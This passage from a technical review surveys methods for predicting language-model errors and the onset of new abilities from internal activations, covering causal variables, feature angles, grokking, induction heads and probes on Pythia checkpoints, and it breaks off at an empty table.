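Park's results support part of each hypothesis. Training on more tasks made representations converge, but the shared map did not ensure that new cities would be represented on it. On the Platonic view, the damage from tasks like distance should shrink as networks learn more tasks, whereas on Kumar and colleagues' account it could persist. The damage persisted in Park's seven-task network and in a version with about four times as many weights, but a language model learns far more than seven tasks.

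## Predicting a language model's errors from its internals

A language model may do a task well and then fail when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the currency symbol in a question about prices. Several groups have tried to predict such errors in trained models. Some use the activations that produce each answer, and others use the angles between features.

### Output confidence as a baseline

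The cheapest predictor is output confidence, the probability that the model gives to its own answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, average the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's n tokens:

confidence = (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.16, and one whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores −0.51, so the second answer is more likely to be wrong.

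They compare predictors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, on five tasks:

- **IOI:** read a sentence in which one of two people is named twice, and output the other name.
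- **PriceTag:** say whether a price lies between two bounds.
- **RAVEL:** name the country a city is in.
- **MMLU:** answer multiple-choice exam questions.
- **UnlearnHP:** follow an instruction to feign ignorance of the Harry Potter books.

Earlier research had proposed a variable that the model computes on the way to each answer. For IOI, it is whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. To locate this variable, the researchers trained a set of directions in the activations. They chose directions for which copying the component along them from one input to another changes the answer as the variable predicts:

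new activations = a + P(b − a)

Here a and b are the activations for the two inputs, and P keeps only the component along the chosen directions. This step uses only inputs that the model answers correctly.

Counterfactual simulation then checks whether an unfamiliar input produces a clear value of the variable:

1. Give the model a sentence in which Li Bai and Du Fu work together and Du Fu gives somebody a book. Suppose it answers "Li Bai", the first name.
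2. Take a familiar sentence that the model answers correctly, in which Anna and Tom work together and Anna gives the book. The answer is "Tom", the second name.
3. Copy the position component from the Li Bai sentence into the Anna sentence and let the network finish. If the component encodes "first", the answer should change to "Anna".
4. Repeat with other familiar sentences. The score is the share of answers that come out as expected.

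A score near 1 means the component reliably produces the same choice elsewhere. A score near 0.5 suggests that "Li Bai" did not come from a clear position signal, so the answer is less trustworthy.

Value probing fits a linear classifier that predicts "first" or "second" from the component, with no copying. Its score is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value. A score of 0.98 suggests a reliable answer, and 0.55 an unreliable one. Value probing takes less compute than counterfactual simulation, which runs the network again for every familiar sentence.

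### Accuracy with and without a shift

For each task, the table gives the AUC on familiar inputs and then on one kind of altered input, using each method's best variant in each setting. The correctness probe is a linear probe fitted to the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would be right.

| Task and change | Output confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
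|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| PriceTag, new currency symbol | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| RAVEL, examples from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| MMLU, distracting extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.85 |

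On familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation had no consistent advantage, and the correctness probe beat it on three of the five tasks. On altered inputs, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten settings, though output confidence did better on the longer Harry Potter passages. Value probing was usually worse than counterfactual simulation.

The difference is clearest in a series of RAVEL prompts that each gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence fell to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

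### Why causally used features can hold up better

Suppose the model makes most of its errors on sentences with American names when the names are rare. A correctness probe could then score well by detecting rare names. If every name in a new set of sentences is rare, the probe gives all the sentences similar scores and can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The position variable doesn't have this weakness, because the model's usual method depends on the right position whatever the names are.

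The results for Chinese names fit this explanation. The score of a correctness probe on the last token fell from 0.82 to 0.61, while that of a probe on the place where the model stores the position fell only from 0.91 to 0.81. However, when the researchers rephrased the sentence as a question about a story, the position probe scored 0.67, lower than the 0.75 for a probe on background features with no causal role. Causal use therefore makes a feature more likely to keep predicting correctness when the prompt changes, but does not guarantee it.

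Value probing also uses the position component, but its score fell to 0.61 on Chinese names. This may be because its classifier was trained on American names, whereas counterfactual simulation uses the rest of the network to process the component.

A feature can also predict behavior without helping to produce it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. The first accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses, and the second also requires the parentheses to nest properly. Only the first rule accepts the string ")(".

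Networks with attention heads that tracked where the nesting failed on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. But in networks with one type of these heads, replacing the attention patterns with uniform attention made the networks follow the rule more often, which suggests that the heads hindered the rule even though their presence was a sign of it.

Such a correlation is useful only if it holds across many comparable networks. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) also used a large collection of networks, in this case image classifiers. The geometry of the classifiers' activations on familiar images predicted their performance on new categories better than their accuracy on familiar images did. A developer with one large training run has no such collection from which to learn the correlation.

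### A second test on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both of Huang and colleagues' methods to programming. Two models wrote programs and then judged, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. The researchers predicted whether these verdicts were right.

They first fitted the predictors on one programming language and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.73 for both causal methods and from 0.76 to 0.67 for an ordinary probe. The AUC for confidence stayed at 0.64. For gpt-oss-20b, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

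Changing the type of problem reduced performance more. When the researchers fitted the predictors on competitive programming problems and tested them on practical tasks, the causal methods fell to between 0.45 and 0.49 for Qwen3-Coder, no better than chance, while confidence scored 0.55.

Campos and colleagues also found that a component can control an answer without indicating whether the answer is right. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying the component produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but value probing there scored only 0.52 to 0.58.

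Predicting whether the program itself worked was easier, and confidence was a much stronger baseline. For Qwen3-Coder, confidence scored 0.76, and its score barely fell when the language changed. The causal methods scored about 0.05 higher than confidence after the change. For gpt-oss-20b, no trained method scored significantly higher than confidence.

Much of the signal came from the difficulty of the problem. A probe that used only Qwen3-Coder's activations for the problem, before the model wrote any code, scored 0.89 on familiar languages, the same as a probe that also used the program. A developer can use such a probe to decide which problems need checking, but not to choose among several attempts at the same problem. When the language changed, the predictors ranked a working program above a failed one for the same problem only 58% to 64% of the time.

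Other studies find that probes have little advantage over confidence. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a correctness probe on Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.68 and confidence scored 0.70. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe that predicts when a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems scored 0.76. A measure of how widely the model spreads its output probabilities scored 0.73, which was within the margin of error.

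Comparing a probe's reading with the model's answer may be more useful. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) asked models which of eight actions a prompt had paired with a given noun. A score based on whether the probe and the model agreed had an AUC 0.079 higher than the model's confidence. The probe's confidence added almost nothing.

### Predicting failures from angles

Confidence, correctness probes and the two causal methods all require running the model on at least the question. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict errors before giving the model the question. Their method applies to questions that combine two things the model has already learned.

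For example, a model may correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but still fail to give the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers record the activations for the two simple questions and measure the angle between them. If the angle is small, they predict that the model will fail on the combined question. They reason that features with similar directions interfere when both are active, as with the taxi network's overlapping intersections.

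The measure for k features with directions a₁, …, aₖ is

interference = the largest value, over all i, of (1/k) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over j ≠ i

For two features, this is half the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. An angle of 90 degrees gives 0, 60 degrees gives 0.25 and 30 degrees gives 0.43.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that features with almost parallel directions can still be read separately, so overlapping features don't always interfere. Lu and colleagues therefore assume that the later layers decode the activations imperfectly, so noise does more harm when features overlap.

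### Removing the effect of formatting

Activations also reflect the format and general topic of a prompt, and these can overwhelm the features of interest. Suppose three simple questions produce these activations:

- Question A: (10, 0, 1, 0)
- Question B: (10, 0, 0, 1)
- Question C: (0, 10, 1, 0)

A and B share a format, which produces the 10 in their first coordinate, and C has a different format. The raw cosine is 0.99 for A and B and 0.01 for A and C, so A and B appear to interfere. Lu and colleagues group the activations into clusters and subtract each cluster's average. If the averages here are (10, 0, 0, 0) for the cluster containing A and B and (0, 10, 0, 0) for the one containing C, the cosine becomes 0 for A and B and 1 for A and C, so A and C now appear to interfere instead.

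Without this correction, more interference was associated with more correct answers in the real data for Llama-3.2-3B, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

### The size of the effect

Lu and colleagues tested only combined questions for which the model answered both simple questions correctly. They ranked these questions from most to least interference and measured how well the ranking put failures first, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the model's failure rate on these questions.

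| Model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference | Correlation of interference with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |

The effect is real but small. Interference explains about 2% to 4% of the variation in whether individual answers are correct, based on the squared correlations. The paper also reports correlations of around 0.9 in magnitude, but these are across groups of questions, and averaging within each group removes most of the variation between answers.

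The method also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, and it did so without using a translation of the question. Across three models and ten languages, it did better than a random ranking in 29 of 30 cases. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model stores some facts directly in Chinese.

The angles may partly measure how hard a question is for any model. The researchers trained 75 small networks on the same artificial commands, such as "jump twice", with different random starting points. They then predicted each network's errors from its own angles and from those of each of the other 74. On average, a network's own angles predicted its errors better than the angles of about 41 of the other networks did, compared with 37 expected by chance. This comparison is noisy because the networks made errors on only about 1.5% of commands.

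### Known tasks and new abilities

Counterfactual simulation requires a task that the model already performs, a proposed variable, and a set of correct answers for locating that variable in the model. On the name and price tasks, anyone who knows the rule can work out the right answer directly, so predicting errors there mainly tests the method. The exam questions are more realistic, but Huang and colleagues could use only the mechanism for choosing among lettered options. On the familiar version of that task, counterfactual simulation was slightly worse than confidence at predicting errors.

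A model that has not yet gained an ability may give no correct answers and have no working mechanism to locate. Ordinary correctness probes do not solve this problem. According to *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), they transfer fairly well to new datasets in the same domain but not consistently to other domains. The probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) detected near misses more often than failures caused by capability gaps.

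Feature angles come closer to forecasting a new ability, because they apply to combinations of abilities that nobody has tested. But the researcher must know which simpler abilities the new one combines, and the model must already have them. Lu and colleagues also used some combined questions with known results to choose which layer to read.

The predictions were less consistent for whole types of question than for individual questions. The correlation between interference and average accuracy was −0.61 for Llama-3.2-3B but not statistically significant for OLMo-7B or Qwen2.5-14B. The models had already finished training, so the results do not show whether the angles widen before a model learns to combine what it knows.

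## Sudden learning in small networks and its early signs

World models would be most useful to a forecaster if they helped predict abilities that appear abruptly. But researchers disagree about how often abilities appear this way, because the way a test is scored can make gradual progress look sudden.

### Abrupt gains and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would predict continued failure, and this kind of reasoning has misled experts. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights did no better than chance on a test of word meanings,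 and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the suggested change of architecture.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the metric. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then

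exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the loss per token halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
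| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would almost certainly both score zero, although the second gets more than twice as many tokens right as the first. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size, and larger test sets showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that some abilities emerge abruptly.

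A smooth metric can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in a model's probabilities. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's error is half the first's, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Smooth metrics also don't always help predict when sharp ones will rise. Wei and colleagues had already seen the loss on correct answers improve while accuracy stayed flat, but they could not use that loss to predict when accuracy would improve.

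Random variation between training runs can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points, called seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, even when measured with a continuous metric. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

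Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing one or more failures followed only by successes, which looks like a threshold. The jump is real for those models, but different random seeds could put it at a different size.

### Grokking

Abrupt learning also happens within a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders, using some of the possible problems for training and the rest for testing. On division modulo 97, a network answered almost all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the test questions until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to answer nearly all of them correctly. Power and colleagues called this delayed success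 grokking.

Training accuracy gives no warning of grokking because it is already near its maximum beforehand. Networks don't always generalize, either. On one of the more complicated formulas, none did within the allotted training, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. (Nanda also led the study that found a linear board representation in Othello-GPT.) They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

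The finished network adds by rotation, much as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network does this as follows:

1. It represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
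2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

A single frequency does not separate right and wrong answers well. At k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network adds up scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the wrong one 1.4.

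Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its loss, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. The network's output therefore depends on this circle of numbers, which is a small world model of the arithmetic.

### A circuit that forms while test loss is flat

Nanda and colleagues used this finding to define two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output, and it falls as the rotation method starts to work. Excluded loss is the training loss when only those five are removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers. The researchers computed both measures for earlier epochs (passes through the training data).

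| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network memorizes first, then builds the circuit for rotation over about 8,000 epochs while its test loss hardly changes. Test loss drops only when the network loses its memorized answers. Training included weight decay, which favors rotation because it needs smaller weights than memorization does. Before the drop, the network has a capability overhang, since it contains much of a working method that doesn't show in its ordinary answers.

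However, nobody could have used these measures to make a forecast. At epoch 5,000, a forecaster would not have known that the network would add by rotation, or which five of the 56 possible frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the transition will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

Understanding the mechanism did help with another kind of prediction. Barez and colleagues describe later work that explains grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Researchers used this explanation to correctly predict two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing.

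### Warning signs that do not need the circuit

Other researchers have looked for signs of grokking that require no knowledge of the mechanism. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of training examples matters. Starting from the same weights, the experimenter trains one copy on batch A and then batch B, and another on B and then A. The signal is the distance between the resulting weights, adjusted for the size of the steps:

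defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two batches, and η is the step size.

Xu tested the signal on two tasks, translating commands into actions and tracking the depth of nested parentheses. The signal rose before generalization in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked the first task and all 15 that grokked the second. In the slowest runs, the lead time was at least 90% of the time to grokking.

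But an alarm that early is little help in predicting when the ability will arrive. For the command task, Xu fits the lead time as 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks. When t is above about 39,000, the formula gives a lead time longer than t itself, so it cannot hold for runs that grok that late. Only one run on each task failed to grok, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

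*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports another internal measure that, 100 to 200 epochs before grokking, separates runs that will grok from runs that will not. The pattern is clear only when the researchers line up the runs by when they grokked, which a forecaster would not yet know.

In a single-author study of small models, Howe shows how such signals can fail. The first half of the study examines 466 grokking runs, some with interventions that changed the time of grokking by up to a factor of about 100. One probe, which needed no labels describing the structure it should find, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test with criteria fixed in advance, it gave false alarms on new runs that could not generalize. It had mostly been detecting Howe's interventions rather than the approach of grokking.

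The overall size of the weights also gave early warning in ordinary runs, but its median lead fell to zero when an intervention held that size fixed. A forecaster that combined several features gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs and also failed under the interventions. Howe got 12,400 steps of warning under the same interventions by combining a probe for the learned content with the range of weight sizes in which earlier work had found grokking to be possible.

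In a set of arithmetic runs, some networks had built the complete structure, but something else kept them from generalizing. These networks showed stronger signs of progress than the ones about to generalize, and no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%. This result bears directly on world models, because even a well-formed representation was not enough to predict the ability.

### Induction heads

The second half of Howe's study concerns induction. If a text mentions "Vorn Teklis" and later says "Vorn" again, a model capable of induction predicts "Teklis", even if neither word occurred in its training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads do this:

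1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next one. The activations at "Teklis" now record that "Vorn" came before it.
2. At the second "Vorn", an induction head in a later layer looks for a token that came after "Vorn". It finds "Teklis" and raises the probability of that token.

A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the induction head needs the output of the previous-token head.

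Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly in models of every size with more than one layer, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text improved sharply over the same period, causing a visible bump in the training loss. Removing the induction heads from small models that contained only attention layers eliminated almost all of this ability. For large models, the evidence that induction heads produce this ability is mostly correlational.

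Induction is a method for copying patterns and doesn't model any particular domain, so forecasting it tests whether an internal sign can give early warning, but not whether a world model can.

Much of the timing is predictable without looking inside the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it depends on the number of sequences per training step (B) and the length of each sequence (C):

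tokens before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. The formula's predictions correlated with the observed times at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula makes the same prediction for every run with the same settings, so it cannot predict which of those runs will learn induction first.

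### Forecasts for thirty runs

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds. The training data came from an artificial language in which passages repeat at varying distances, so a network cannot copy them just by looking back a fixed number of tokens. Howe counted induction as present when repetition improved the network's predictions by at least 2 nats (units of loss) at two consecutive checks, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the right token by about 7.4. The early sign was a first-layer head giving at least 10% of its attention, on average, to the previous token.

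Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm and the best threshold on training loss predicted the order in which the runs developed it equally well, each with a correlation of 0.977. But the alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, and the loss threshold a median of only 50. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps early in every run, while the loss threshold came 25 steps late in at least one. The slight improvement in copying before the jump did not predict when the jump came (correlation −0.03).

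These results are impressive, but the runs did not differ much. Someone who knew the range from earlier runs could have forecast step 6,525 every time and been wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe's method gave a narrower window of 300 steps, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe set the window using 15 runs, and it contained the event in all of the other 15. Howe fixed the rule before training 20 more networks. The window contained the event in all 10 runs with a wider network and fewer repetitions, and in 9 of the 10 with a new artificial language.

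The window depended on the pace of training. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe then noticed that, across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event:

expected time of induction ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 thus gives a forecast of step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. This rule held in all five runs of a new test at a different learning rate. Nobody has explained why the fraction is 84%, and it might differ for other abilities.

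### Runs in which induction cannot appear

The simple rule gave no false alarms in the ten runs from which Howe had removed all repetition. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form anyway, but it never did, because the current token alone was enough to predict the next one in this language.

In a second language, the next token also depends on the previous one. The head therefore formed even without repetition, between steps 650 and 4,400, and the simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. Adding the condition that copying must also have improved slightly at the same check removed these false alarms. In ten other runs on this language, where the network did learn induction, the combined alarm ranked the runs perfectly and had a median lead of 1,900 steps.

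Ordinary text resembles the second language more than the first, since pairs of words often help predict the next word. The simple rule would therefore probably give false alarms on real text if something else prevented induction. The combined rule depends partly on behavior, so it works only after the ability has begun to show.

### Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

Howe also checked models trained by others. In five training runs from Pythia, a family of open language models with many public checkpoints, the previous-token score was already 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, while repetition improved predictions by only 0.02 nats. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the improvement was 9.7 nats. The previous-token head also came before induction in the OLMo family. At 8 billion tokens, the first OLMo model had the head but was below the threshold for induction. It had crossed that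 threshold by 12 billion. OLMo-2 had the head but no induction at 1 billion tokens, and its next checkpoint was at 21 billion.

In these models, which were trained on ordinary text, the previous-token head appears before induction. We can't tell from them how accurately its appearance would predict when induction develops, because the checkpoints are far apart and all five Pythia runs learned induction in the same interval.

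A better test might use abilities that appear later. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. The same ability appeared at very different times in different runs, and in some small models it never appeared. They took the last checkpoint without an ability and gave up to 16 of its attention heads the attention patterns from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network was nearly ready. The experiment explains the jump but doesn't provide an early sign of it, because they chose the heads and patterns using the checkpoint that already had the ability, and the patterns changed at about the same time as the behavior.

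### Why the forecaster must know the mechanism

Howe knew what to measure because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out the mechanism behind induction. Their work provided the early sign, a reason to expect it before the ability, and two ways to block the ability so that Howe could measure false alarms. It also suggested how the simple rule might fail, since a previous-token head is only one part of induction and can be useful for other things. Howe still needed completed training runs to learn how long the gap between the sign and the ability would be.

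For most abilities that worry developers, nobody has this knowledge. Probing for a world model has the same limitation, because someone must know which representation the ability requires and what else the network needs to use it.

Researchers could study the mechanism in a small model and then look for its parts in a larger one. This is plausible for induction, which develops in models of nearly every size. It is harder for an ability that is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, because small models lack it. Researchers might still find some of the ability's components in small models, but they could not watch them combine there.

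## Probes followed through the training of open language models

Howe knew which mechanism to look for. Researchers without that knowledge have tracked more general measures across the saved checkpoints of open models, mainly Pythia, whose models trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Most of the changes they found occur in the first 1% of training, too early to indicate when a later ability will appear.

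### RankMe

RankMe estimates how many directions a set of activations effectively uses. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, computed it separately for each task. The final-layer activations for a set of example prompts form a table with one row per prompt. The table's singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

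RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

If four directions have equal singular values, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 97% of the sum of the singular values and the other three have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

Billa trained networks of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplying. RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task at every size, then recovered. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at or above 50% for three checkpoints in a row. The networks usually learned the five easy tasks during the fall in RankMe or soon after. Addition, multiplication and remainders took longer. At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe always reached its lowest point before the network learned these three tasks.

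This record is less impressive than it sounds, because a collapse that happens for every task within 1,000 steps will precede anything that takes longer to learn. RankMe also collapsed and recovered on multiplication in the smallest network, which never learned to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers. Billa leaves this false alarm out of the success rate. The depth of the collapse did not predict the order in which networks learned the hard tasks.

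A simpler measure, the log-probability of the right answer, rose even earlier. At all five model sizes Billa compared, it had completed a quarter of its rise on the hard tasks by the time RankMe reached its lowest point. It was no better as a forecast, since accuracy was still 10% or less. The networks had probably learned which characters an answer contains but not how to calculate it.

### Logical deduction in Pythia

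Billa then computed RankMe for three Pythia models. RankMe reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256 on seven standard benchmarks and gave no warning. Billa attributes this to the tasks being easy for the larger models. To find a harder task, Billa screened seven more benchmarks and chose logical deduction, which requires putting several objects in order.

Pythia-2.8B scored 0% on this task through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe had collapsed by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, so Billa reports that the ability appeared about 49,000 steps after the recovery. But RankMe collapsed at the same step in Pythia-410M, to a similar low point (6.8, compared with 7.8 in Pythia-2.8B), and that model's accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. A forecaster at step 1,000 could not have used the collapse to tell which model would learn the task.

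RankMe in smaller models does predict RankMe in larger ones. The seven standard benchmarks fell in nearly the same order by RankMe in Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, with a correlation above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints. But the contrast on logical deduction shows that models with similar RankMe curves can differ in ability.

Other internal measures change about as early. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that two measures of how activations develop across the layers of Pythia-1.4B jump between steps 256 and 512. According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), the activations of Pythia-1B change markedly between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 60 to 1,900). The model's accuracy on a grammar test rises from about 50% to over 90% in the same period. By Billa's rule, any of these changes would count as a precursor of every ability that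 appears later.

### Answers that a probe reads first

Probes are more specific than RankMe because they test for the answer to a particular task. At the last checkpoint before Billa's networks learned each task, a linear probe identified the characters of the right answer with 70% to 99% accuracy, but the networks themselves gave the right answer at most half the time.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the probe was scored on each character and the network only on complete answers. In the smallest network, the probe was right on 75% of characters in two-digit addition. If its errors were independent, it would get 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit answers entirely right. The network's 43% falls within that range. The gap is clearer in copying, where the probe's 81% per character would, on the same assumption, give about 35% of five-character answers, while the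 network copied none correctly.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, explain why such gaps arise early in training. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its last-layer activations by a list of weights for that token:

score of token v = a · w_v

Each token has a list of weights, and these lists together form the readout, which the model also has to learn. Suppose the activations after "The keys to the cabinet" are (1, 3), and the weights for "are" minus those for "is" are (0.5, −0.2). The difference in scores is −0.1, so "is" scores higher. If training changes the difference in weights to (0.5, 0.2), the same activations give 1.1, and "are" scores higher. A probe can therefore find a direction that separates singular from plural before the readout has learned to use one.

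In Pythia-6.9B, a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural was nearly perfect by step 512, while the model still chose between verbs at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance, so the original probe was detecting something the model had learned. The readout also lagged behind the activations on ordinary text. When He and colleagues applied Pythia-1B's readout from step 1,000 to its activations from step 256, the loss on Wikipedia text fell by 1.50 nats.

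This delay depends on the training settings. He et al. trained three models with 31 million weights that differed only in the learning rate of the readout. The gap between probe and output closed by step 2,048 in the model with the lowest readout learning rate, and by step 1,024 in the other two. All three models had nearly the same final loss. A forecaster would therefore have to recalibrate the lead time even for settings that barely affect final loss.

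He and colleagues found the largest delay early in training. That delay could help date abilities that appear in the first few thousand steps, but it does not explain why logical deduction took Pythia-2.8B another 49,000 steps.

### A probe that starts at its ceiling

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared what a probe could read with what the model used, in six Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion weights. The study covered eight checkpoints and four families of tasks, some of which added distracting cues or set the answer against the model's prior expectations. The probe's AUC was at least 0.99 at every size from step 1,000, the first checkpoint. The model's own scores for the answers improved much more slowly:

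| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
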